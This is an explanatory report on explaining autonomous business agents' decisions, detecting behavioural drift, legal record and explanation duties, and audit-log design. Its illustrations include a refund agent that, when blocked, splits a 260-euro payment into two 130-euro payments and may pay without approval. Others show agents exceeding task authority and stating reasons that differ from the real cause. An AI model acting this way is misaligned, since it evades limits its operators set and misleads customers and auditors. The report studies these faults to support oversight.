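# Explaining the Decisions of Autonomous Business Agents and Detecting Drift in Their Behaviour

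## Business agents, their explanations and behavioural drift

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as databases or payment services, and acting on the results. Companies let agents approve refunds, pay invoices, screen job applicants and trade. Delegating these decisions raises two problems. First, the people whom a decision affects, and those who must check it, want to know why the agent acted as it did and who is responsible for it. Second, an agent that behaved acceptably when the company approved it may behave differently some months later, a change known as behavioural drift. The two problems are hard to treat separately, because showing that an agent has changed requires a description of how it behaved before, and drift can make a previously accurate explanation false.

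### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that drives Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The same loop drives agents at a service desk. A program surrounding the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

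An invented retailer uses a refund agent that handles 2,000 requests a week and approves 60% of them. The agent can pay up to 200 euros on its own and escalates anything larger to a member of staff. A customer asks for 140 euros back for a coffee grinder. The agent reads her message, queries the order database, fetches the returns policy and checks her account, then calls the payment service or writes a refusal. Bolin points out that a software agent's closing message is only part of its output. Here the payment matters more than the message, which may not describe it accurately.

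The established methods of explainable AI take one input and one output and score how much each part of the input contributed. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, argue that this is the wrong unit for an agent. Their unit is the trajectory, the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

Here s is the agent's internal state at a given step, a is the action it takes (often a tool call) and o is the result it gets back. Whether the agent succeeds depends on the whole sequence. If the refund agent misreads the delivery date at its second step, it can wrongly refuse the refund even if every later step is sensible, and its final message will look just like that of a correct refusal.

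Their evidence comes from 50 airline customer-service tasks in a public benchmark, a setting close to the refund desk. An agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the tasks, and a second language model, which was not given the outcomes, read the trace of each run and marked six kinds of fault. The agent tracked the state of the case inconsistently in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, and runs without it 74%. The sample is small, and the percentages fit 19 failed runs, while the paper's accuracy figure implies 22, so the direction of the finding is more trustworthy than its size. The model also dates from April 2025, so the result doesn't establish how often current agents make this mistake. There is still reason to expect it in some form, because an agent's earlier decisions shape its later reasoning and early errors therefore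 propagate. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this among the basic risks of agents.

A trace is the recorded part of a trajectory, and it can leave out a good deal. In Codex, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI can decrypt on its servers. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the harness replaces the history with a shorter version, part of which is also encrypted. A company that stored everything it received from such a model would still be unable to read some of it.

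### Who asks, and what they ask

When the agent refuses the 140-euro refund, the customer asks why. She needs an answer short enough to read and specific enough to contest, not a list of database calls. An auditor asks whether the agent followed the refund policy and, if it did not, who is responsible. The operator, meaning the retailer's staff who run the agent, asks what broke. The regulator is concerned more with the system than the decision, and asks whether the agent now handling refunds is still the one that somebody assessed.

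*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) treats explanation as a condition of procedural justice and concludes that different groups may need different explanations of the same model. Other papers list more audiences. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026), a research manifesto on agents in company workflows, names process owners and business analysts, who may hesitate to rely on a decision if they cannot see the reasons for it. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) adds verification and insurance bodies, which stand between developers and regulators. Most of these fit within the four audiences, because an insurer largely asks the same questions as an auditor, and a process owner the same questions as an operator.

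There is some survey evidence on what companies want. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and domain experts and drew on a survey of 370 executives. Of the executives, 76.1% rated audit trails that trace an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% gave automatic blocks on policy violations the same rating. The interviewees often valued decision traces, which include the agent's written reasoning and its tool calls, above plain logs of inputs and outputs. They also wanted the context of each decision, such as which permissions the agent held at that moment. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, a vendor in this market, and they asked no customers. Their figures show what governance staff want but don't show that it works.

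The regulator's question has the least to do with any single refund. It is about what Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call runtime assurance, in the companion report on agentic risk management to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. This means that developers and deployers should be able to tell whether an agent is still the same as when they validated it or has drifted. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, likewise lists "does the system continue to work as intended?" separately from whether it complies with regulations. An agent that still works as intended may no longer comply if the regulations change.

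### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused terms. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it if auditors can tell whether it followed the policy and who is to blame for any breach. A system has auditability if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for them to do this. Auditing means reconstructing what happened from that evidence and reaching a verdict.

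Nian and colleagues give the example of an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An ordinary monitoring dashboard may show that an email went out, but the auditor has to establish what the agent did, whether policy allowed it, and whether the agent, an outside tool or the employee who approved the message is responsible. Nian and colleagues break auditability into five dimensions, ranging from whether the actions were recorded at all to whether anyone could have altered the record.

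They also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is close to true by definition, given how they define accountability. In the everyday sense of the word, a court could hold the retailer accountable by making it repay a customer, without seeing any log entries. But without evidence, the retailer could not find out whether the fault lay with the model, the order database or a manager who had edited the policy. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* describes how this leads the provider to blame the deployment, the deploying organisation to blame technical complexity, and the user to claim to have followed a recommendation.

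### Record, reason, cause and justification

People who ask for an explanation of a decision may want any of four things. Suppose the customer had simply changed her mind about the grinder and the agent had refused her.

| Account | The refusal of 140 euros |
|---|---|
| Record: what happened | The agent fetched the order (delivered 41 days earlier), the returns policy and the customer's account, made no payment, and sent a refusal at 14:02. |
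| Reason: what the agent wrote about why it acted | "The 30-day return window has closed." |
| Cause: what made the difference | A note on the account about two earlier refunds. If staff rerun the case without the note, the agent approves it. If they keep the note and move the delivery to 20 days ago, the agent still refuses. |
| Justification: why the decision is acceptable | The policy allows refunds for unwanted goods only within 30 days. |

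Every entry in the table is true, but the agent's stated reason matches only the justification, not the cause. The customer has no grounds for complaint, and an auditor who compares the decision with the policy will pass it. But the agent will also refuse the next customer who has two earlier refunds and returns something on day 20, this time wrongly. An operator who relied on the stated reason would never look at the account notes.

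Chaduvula and colleagues point out that reasoning traces are self-reported and can diverge from what drove the behaviour, and they recommend comparing each stated intention with the action that followed. That check would not help in the grinder case, because the agent said it would refuse and then did. The note's influence is visible only in the reruns. A complete record has a different weakness, which is that it may be hard to understand. Bengio and colleagues distinguish auditability, whether someone can reconstruct the agent's actions, from legibility, whether anyone can understand them. An accurate log of a thousand lines may be enough for an auditor but useless to a customer.

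### What counts as drift

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts, relative to its baseline, that exceeds its ordinary variation between runs. The baseline is the agent's earlier, approved behaviour.

Language models usually produce varying outputs from the same input, so some variation in the approval rate is normal. If each of the 2,000 weekly requests had an independent 60% chance of approval, the number of approvals would have a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 22, which is 1.1 percentage points. A weekly rate between 58% and 62% would then be no sign of drift. That spread combines the agent's randomness with chance differences in which requests arrive. The retailer would have to submit identical cases many times to isolate the agent's share. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) makes such repetition the first step,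 because without a baseline nobody can tell a real change from noise. Confusingly, it calls the ordinary variation "baseline behavioural drift".

A change in the mix of cases can also look like drift. Suppose half the requests concern damaged goods, of which the agent approves 80%, and half concern unwanted goods, of which it approves 40%, giving an overall approval rate of 60%. In January, people return unwanted presents, and unwanted goods make up three quarters of all requests. The overall rate drops to 50%, far outside the normal range, although the agent treats each kind of case exactly as before. Drift that leaves the overall rate unchanged is easier to miss. If the agent gradually shifts to approving 70% of requests for damaged goods and 50% of those for unwanted goods, and the two kinds are again equally common, the overall rate stays at 60%.

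Some authors use "drift" for a departure within a single run. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) distinguishes drift from a crash or a mere hallucinated answer, and looks for its onset by tracing the trajectory backwards. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term for exceeding the authority that a task gives the agent. Among tasks where this happened at least once, it recurred in more than four fifths of repeated runs on average. A refund agent that pays out 260 euros without asking has drifted in this narrower sense. This does not show that its behaviour has changed since approval, because it may have had the fault from the first day.

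Drift over time has several possible sources. New inputs can take the agent beyond the cases on which it was trained or tested, as when the retailer starts to sell concert tickets. The provider can change the underlying model, which changes how the agent handles every case at once. Context or memory can accumulate, and *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes two ways in which this does harm: stale material crowds out what is relevant, and the agent's own earlier outputs return as inputs, so that small errors compound. The outside servers that supply the agent's tools can change which tools are available, sometimes in the middle of a conversation. Finally, the goal can change, either because a manager adds an instruction to keep refunds down or because the agent stops pursuing its original task during a long run. New inputs are a borderline case of drift. With the concert tickets, neither the model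 nor its instructions have changed, so the result could strictly be called a change in cases, but the agent is still making decisions of a kind that nobody approved.

Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about what is needed to explain an agent's decisions and detect drift. Some think a complete record of actions is enough, while others think the agent should also state its reasons. A more sceptical group accepts only explanations obtained by testing the system, as in the reruns of the grinder case. Advocates of statistical monitoring would watch behaviour and do without explanations. These groups disagree about whether an agent's stated reasons match the real causes of its actions, and whether responsibility can be assigned from a record alone. They also disagree about how long a tested explanation stays true once the model or the tools change, whether changes in explanations reveal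 drift that isn't visible in approval rates, and when a drifted agent needs correction or a new assessment.

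## What laws and regulators require to be recorded and explained

Legislators have imposed three duties: to keep records of what a system did, to explain the system to the people who run it, and to explain a particular decision to the person it affects. A company can meet one of these duties and still fail another.

Much of the detail comes from the European Union's AI Act. The Act divides legal duties between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If the retailer buys a finished agent, the vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer builds its own agent on OpenAI's model, the retailer is both, and OpenAI is separately responsible for the model.

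### Which agents the rules reach

The AI Act does not treat agents as a legal category. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act's duties depend on the field in which a system operates, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, has since added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of technology codes that inspection bodies use when applying for authorisation.

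Nearly all the Act's duties on records and explanation apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment and the assessment of creditworthiness. AI in regulated products such as medical devices can also be high-risk, but few business agents are in this category. Under these criteria, Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. They classify an agent that processes invoices as high-risk only if it also assesses someone's creditworthiness, and a customer-service agent that pays refunds as high-risk only if it forms part of a credit or insurance decision.

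The retailer's refund agent is therefore probably not high-risk. Under Article 50, the system must let customers know that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, as Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, notes. But the AI Act doesn't oblige the retailer to log the agent's actions or explain a refusal. A hiring agent that ranks applicants for jobs in the retailer's shops and a credit agent that decides who may pay in instalments would both be high-risk, even if they ran on the same model and harness as the refund agent. A trading agent falls outside Annex III, but the EU's financial-markets directive, MiFID II, requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep records that let a supervisor check their compliance.

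The Act exempts systems that fall under Annex III but pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. It never exempts systems that profile people. Some agents are harder to classify because they do several tasks. For example, a hiring agent can schedule interviews, which might qualify for the exemption, and also rank candidates, which would not. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

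The European Commission has drafted guidelines on this classification, covering general principles, regulated products and Annex III. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* dates the draft to 19 May 2026, and Kowalski still described the guidelines as a draft on 13 August. Before they appeared, Nannini and colleagues had found no guidance from the Commission's AI Office specifically on agents, and the Commission's help desk called its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

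### Keeping records

*Article 12*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose). They must also support the provider's monitoring of the system after its release and let the deployer monitor its operation.

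These purposes make record-keeping relevant to detecting drift. An auditor investigating one rejected application needs a good record of that application, but finding out whether the hiring agent has changed requires comparable records of many applications from different months. A provider that designed its logs only for investigating complaints could easily omit information needed for that comparison, such as which version of the model produced each ranking.

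*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives a specific list of what to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Hiring and credit systems have no such list, and appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* concludes that providers must work out the necessary data from their own risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Two vendors of hiring agents could therefore reach different conclusions about whether to keep the text that the agent retrieved, the results of its tool calls or its written reasoning.

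Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers respectively to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is short for measuring drift. Suppose a vendor releases the hiring agent in January, and in October the retailer's staff suspect that it has begun to mark down applicants with career breaks. If both companies kept logs for only six months, the January logs are gone. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years, so an authority could still read how the agent was supposed to behave in January, but could not compare the agent's actual behaviour then with its behaviour now.

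Six months is arguably too short to be an "appropriate" period for keeping logs that must help to reveal substantial modifications. However, the logs contain applicants' personal data, which EU data protection law forbids companies to keep for longer than they need. A company that wants a long baseline has to justify keeping the data that long, or store only results from which nobody can identify the applicants.

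Article 72 comes closest to requiring drift detection. The provider must actively collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. However, the Act sets no measurements, thresholds or intervals for this monitoring. The Commission was originally to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility.

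Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. This is a legal interpretation, not a ruling. The reasoning is sound, since a provider that cannot trace a change can hardly show that the changed system still complies, but it leaves open how much tracing is enough.

Technical standards are supposed to answer such questions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. A supporting draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 prEN 18229-1 was still a working draft that had not reached public enquiry, and that confidentiality rules kept them from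 discussing its wording. The European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026. Their delays were one of the main reasons given in the Omnibus for postponing the high-risk duties.

### Explaining the system to its operators

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and explain how to collect and interpret its logs. The instructions must also list any changes the provider had already planned at the initial assessment. If staff notice the hiring agent behaving differently, they can at least check whether the provider had announced the change.

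The Act is less demanding about explanations of individual outputs. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider could argue that its agent has no such ability, so there is nothing to describe. It would still have to meet the general requirement that deployers can interpret the output, but that requirement doesn't specify whether a ranking with a two-line summary is enough or whether staff need to see what the agent read.

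Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to competent people, monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. The retailer's recruitment staff are therefore among the first people with a legal duty to watch for drift in the hiring agent, though much of what they know about its normal behaviour comes from the vendor.

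The vendor may depend on another company in turn, as users of Codex depend on OpenAI to decrypt part of the model's reasoning. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including suppliers of models, to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It is uncertain whether the duty entitles the maker of a hiring agent to the readable reasoning. Under the amended text, what a supplier owes depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and a supplier could argue that hiding the reasoning is normal practice.

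Companies may also have to explain their systems to regulators. The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority over most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The Office can order the companies concerned to give it access to those systems, explain them and retain relevant data. A hiring agent that OpenAI built on its own model would come under this power, but a national authority would generally oversee one that an independent vendor built on the same model.

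### Explaining a decision to the person affected

The older European rules on individual decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

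Both articles apply whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk, so they can cover the refund agent, but its decisions may not meet their threshold. The refusal in the grinder case probably had no legal effect, because the retailer owed the customer nothing. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses on day 20 has a better argument, because she loses money that the policy promised her. The credit agent is a much clearer case, and the hiring agent would also qualify if it rejected applicants without any real human decision.

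Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, may still apply when a member of staff, such as a recruiter, approves every recommendation. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, December 2023), the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where the lender that received the score relied on it heavily.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile operator had refused someone a phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment rated the person's creditworthiness too low. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Providing a complex formula or describing every step would not meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell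 the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

This ruling counts against explaining an agent's decision with either a raw log or a plausible but false reason. A list of the refund agent's tool calls would be no more useful to the customer than a formula. The agent's stated reason in the grinder case is easy to understand but omits the account note that changed the decision. The reruns that revealed the note's influence produced the kind of explanation the Court suggested.

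The ruling concerned credit scoring, though, and the analogy to agents has limits. The inputs to a conventional credit score are fixed in advance, so the company knows which data it can vary. An agent chooses which records to read, and changing one piece of data may lead it to read different ones. The Court also held that a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A company therefore cannot refuse to explain just because its vendor regards the model as confidential.

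The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, a person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a deployer's decision and the main elements of that decision. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of an Annex III system, and most kinds are covered. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

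Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on the algorithmic society, this makes Article 86's added value questionable if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but it can still be useful. It could help rejected job applicants, for example. If a recruiter reads the agent's ranking, properly reviews the top twenty applications and rejects everyone else, the company can dispute whether the decision was solely automated, as the GDPR would require. Under Article 86, it is enough that the company based its decision on the agent's output.

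### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the hiring and credit agents, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These sections contain Articles 12, 13, 14, 19, 25 and 26.

Articles 72 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), describes the delay as limited to individual obligations and certain categories of system. The Austrian social ministry's consumer manual, *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the same August date for Article 86. On this wording, the right to an explanation was not postponed with the other duties and already applies.

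Article 86 may have little practical effect yet. Article 6, which determines when a system counts as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act, so an employer could argue that no hiring agent is legally high-risk before December 2027. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems in Annex III, which already exists. Article 72 has a similar problem, since it requires providers to monitor compliance with requirements that don't yet apply.

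The Act also has an exemption for existing systems. If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model. This leaves a gap for drift, because a hiring agent released in 2026 could behave quite differently by 2029 after accumulating memory or receiving new kinds of application, and its provider could still argue that the design is the same.

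### Credit and banking in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and the relevant duties come from rules for particular industries. The strictest duty to give reasons concerns credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a person who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The creditor cannot just state that the applicant failed to meet its "internal standards" or scored too low. Under the official commentary, the creditor must disclose the factors it actually considered, even if the applicant may not see why they matter, but need not explain how each factor counted against the applicant. The creditor must generally keep consumer applications, and the recorded information it used to evaluate them, for 25 months.

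Regulation B therefore requires the stated reasons to be true. If the retailer used its credit agent in the United States, it could not simply send applicants the agent's explanation of its decision. It would need grounds for believing that the stated factors were the ones that affected the decision.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau emphasised this in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a creditor must give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex to understand, and in 2023 it warned creditors against picking the closest reason on a sample form when that reason isn't accurate. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B, not the circulars. The duty covers only credit, so it does not help the refund customer or the job applicant.

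On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) (SR 26-2) replaced guidance from 2011 (SR 11-7). The Federal Reserve issued it with two other banking regulators, mainly for banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. It recommends that banks validate their models, compare outputs with real outcomes and check whether each model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. Monitoring an agent for drift would involve similar checks, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

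The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. Banks still have obligations regarding agents. Under the same footnote, banks' own risk management should determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. Regulators can also act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. Regulation B applies to credit refusals whatever technology produced them.

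When a bank's lending agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model as a tool, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that decides when to request a score and what to do with it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin on the guidance, that the regulators planned to ask for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

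### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to assess the risks before deploying an agent and to limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should also decide when a person must approve the agent's actions, test and monitor the agent, and give users the information they need to use it responsibly.

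The framework doesn't depend on whether an agent falls into a high-risk category, so it suits the refund agent better than the AI Act does. It recommends controls like the agent's 200-euro limit. But the framework is voluntary and gives the refused customer no right to an explanation.

### What no rule specifies

| Duty | Audience | Required content | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of high-risk systems (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider, deployer, authorities | Events relevant to risk, substantial modification and monitoring; kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
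| Monitor high-risk systems after release (AI Act, Article 72) | Provider, authorities | Performance data throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan | Formally 2 August 2026, but the requirements to be monitored start later |
| Explain high-risk systems to operators (AI Act, Articles 13 and 14) | Deployer and its staff | Purpose, accuracy, limits, planned changes, means of oversight and use of logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as for logs |
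| Explain a decision based on an Annex III system (AI Act, Article 86) | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; practical effect uncertain |
| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | Person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | Since May 2018; Court ruling of February 2025 |
| Give reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | Credit applicant | The specific principal reasons actually considered | In force |
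| Manage model risk (SR 26-2) | Banks and their supervisors | Non-binding advice on validation and monitoring; excludes agents | 17 April 2026 |
| Govern agents (Singapore's framework) | Organisations that deploy agents | Voluntary limits, human approval, testing and monitoring | January 2026 |

None of these rules lists what a business agent's trace must contain, so a company can't look up whether it must store the page the agent retrieved, the exact version of the model or the reasoning behind a tool call. The European standards may eventually settle some of this for high-risk systems, but they won't bind the operator of an ordinary refund agent.

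The rules also do not prescribe a way to check explanations. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* and Regulation B both require a company to give the real basis of a decision, but neither specifies how to establish that basis when a language model made the decision. A company could ask the agent for its reasons, rerun the case with altered facts or try to reconstruct the decision from the log, and these methods may give conflicting results.

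The rules cover drift least well. The AI Act requires providers to state how accurate a high-risk system is, which gives later monitoring a performance baseline. It does not require them to keep a fixed set of cases, with the agent's decisions on them, for comparison with its later behaviour. No rule in the table specifies how large a change in an agent's approval rate, or in the factors behind its decisions, requires an investigation.

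## The view that a complete record of actions is enough

Companies have long audited their employees without knowing what they were thinking. An auditor who checks a clerk's refunds looks at the receipts, the returns policy and the signature on anything above the clerk's limit. Some researchers think the same approach works for agents. On this view, an auditor has to establish what the agent did, whether the rules allowed it and who was responsible, and can do so from a trustworthy record without a theory of how the language model reached its decision.

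Unlike most explanations, a record also stays true after the agent changes. If the refund agent refused a customer in January, the record of that refusal is still accurate in October, even if the provider has replaced the model and nobody can reproduce the decision. An explanation of how the agent weighs notes on a customer's file may be false by then. Old entries can therefore serve as a baseline for measuring drift.

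Nian and colleagues develop this position furthest in *Auditable Agents*. They consider whether interpretability should be a separate requirement for an auditable system and conclude that requiring good records largely covers it.

### What an auditor needs from the record

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict that an audit should produce:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible party or chain of parties, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each element needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

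| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, in the record; total length of the gaps |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies an auditor can decide from the record; delay between a violation and the point at which the record reveals it |
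| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Strength of protection, on a four-level scale; time needed to verify the record |

Suppose a customer returns a faulty espresso machine that cost 260 euros, which is above the agent's 200-euro limit. The agent queries the order, fetches the policy, reads the customer's account, asks an employee for approval and pays. The first dimension has two measures:

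action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field / all relevant actions

record fidelity = average, over the recorded actions, of (necessary fields recorded / necessary fields)

If the log contains four of the five actions and omits the request for approval, the action coverage rate is 0.8. If each entry needs the tool's name, arguments, result and time, but the log keeps only the name and time, record fidelity is 0.5. A log that records every tool call but nothing about the calls' content would score 1 on action coverage and close to 0 on record fidelity.

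Lifecycle coverage matters when the agent's first attempt fails. Suppose the payment software blocked the 260-euro refund and the agent then made two payments of 130 euros. A log of only successful actions would contain two ordinary payments, both within the limit. In the conceptual paper *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that many of the violations companies care about are sequences of steps that are each permitted. For example, reading a customer database is harmless, but reading it and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak. An auditor can catch the split refund only by examining the entries together, and only if both payments carry the same order number.

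Nian and colleagues call a system auditable if seven of these measures reach thresholds that the company chooses. They give no guidance on choosing the thresholds, so a company could set them low and declare its system auditable.

### How one missing field defeats an audit

The formal part of *Auditable Agents* covers structural policies, which are rules a program can check, such as "payments above 200 euros need prior approval". An auditor who checks a record against such a policy can reach one of three results: the agent complied, the agent violated the policy, or the record doesn't contain enough information to decide.

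Let F(π) be the set of fields needed to decide policy π, and let R be the set of fields that the record preserves across all the steps relevant to π. Nian and colleagues prove that π is undecidable if any field in F(π) is missing from R, because deciding π requires F(π) ⊆ R. They concede that this is "not a deep result", but it has large consequences for anyone designing a log.

For the 200-euro rule, F(π) contains the amount, the time of payment, the approval and the time of approval. Suppose the retailer's log has the amount and time of the espresso refund but no approval field. An employee may have approved the refund over the phone, or the agent may have paid it without asking. The log would look the same either way, and more entries in the same format wouldn't help. If the log had an approval field that the software always filled in when somebody approved, the auditor could conclude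 from an empty field that nobody had.

The proposition is slightly too strong for conditional rules like this one, because the fields an auditor needs depend on the case. An auditor can tell that a 140-euro refund complied without seeing an approval field, since the rule doesn't require approval for that amount. The missing approval field matters only for payments above 200 euros, but those are the only payments for which the retailer wrote the rule.

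Companies should write down their policies before designing their logs. Even then, a rule introduced in June may depend on a field that nobody recorded in January. The company then cannot check whether its agent's earlier behaviour would have complied.

### A log entry, field by field

An entry that allowed an auditor to decide the espresso case might contain the following.

| Field | Entry for the 260-euro refund | What the auditor can do with it |
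|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refund agent 3, session 8841, acting on the customer's request | Trace the payment back to whoever started the task |
| Model and prompt version | Model release of 4 May, system prompt 17 | Separate decisions made before and after a change |
| Inputs | Customer's message and photographs, order record, returns policy 9, account notes | Establish what information the agent had |
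| Tool arguments | Pay 260 euros to the card used for order 50213 | Apply the 200-euro rule |
| Result | Payment accepted at 14:02:09 | Tell a payment from an attempt |
| Policy decision | Above 200 euros, so held for approval at 13:58 | Confirm that the check came before the payment |
| Approver | Employee 118, at 14:01, after viewing the photographs | Assign responsibility for the exception |
| Hash and signature | Hash of the previous entry; signature of the software that wrote this one | Detect later edits |

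The version field matters most for detecting drift. Without it, the retailer could see that approvals rose in May but could not match the rise to a new model or a new prompt.

The approver field is easy to overrate. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an employee given a long text to read under time pressure may approve it without properly reviewing it, and that an agent can break a rule before it reaches the approval step. It therefore helps to record what the employee saw as well as that she clicked "approve".

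### Hash chains and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. With the common function SHA-256, the string has 64 characters. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed logging format, links entries as follows:

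prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))

JCS is a fixed way of writing out a record, so any two computers hashing the same record get the same result. Entry 6 contains the hash of entry 5. If a manager later changes 260 euros to 160 in entry 5, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 6, and an auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

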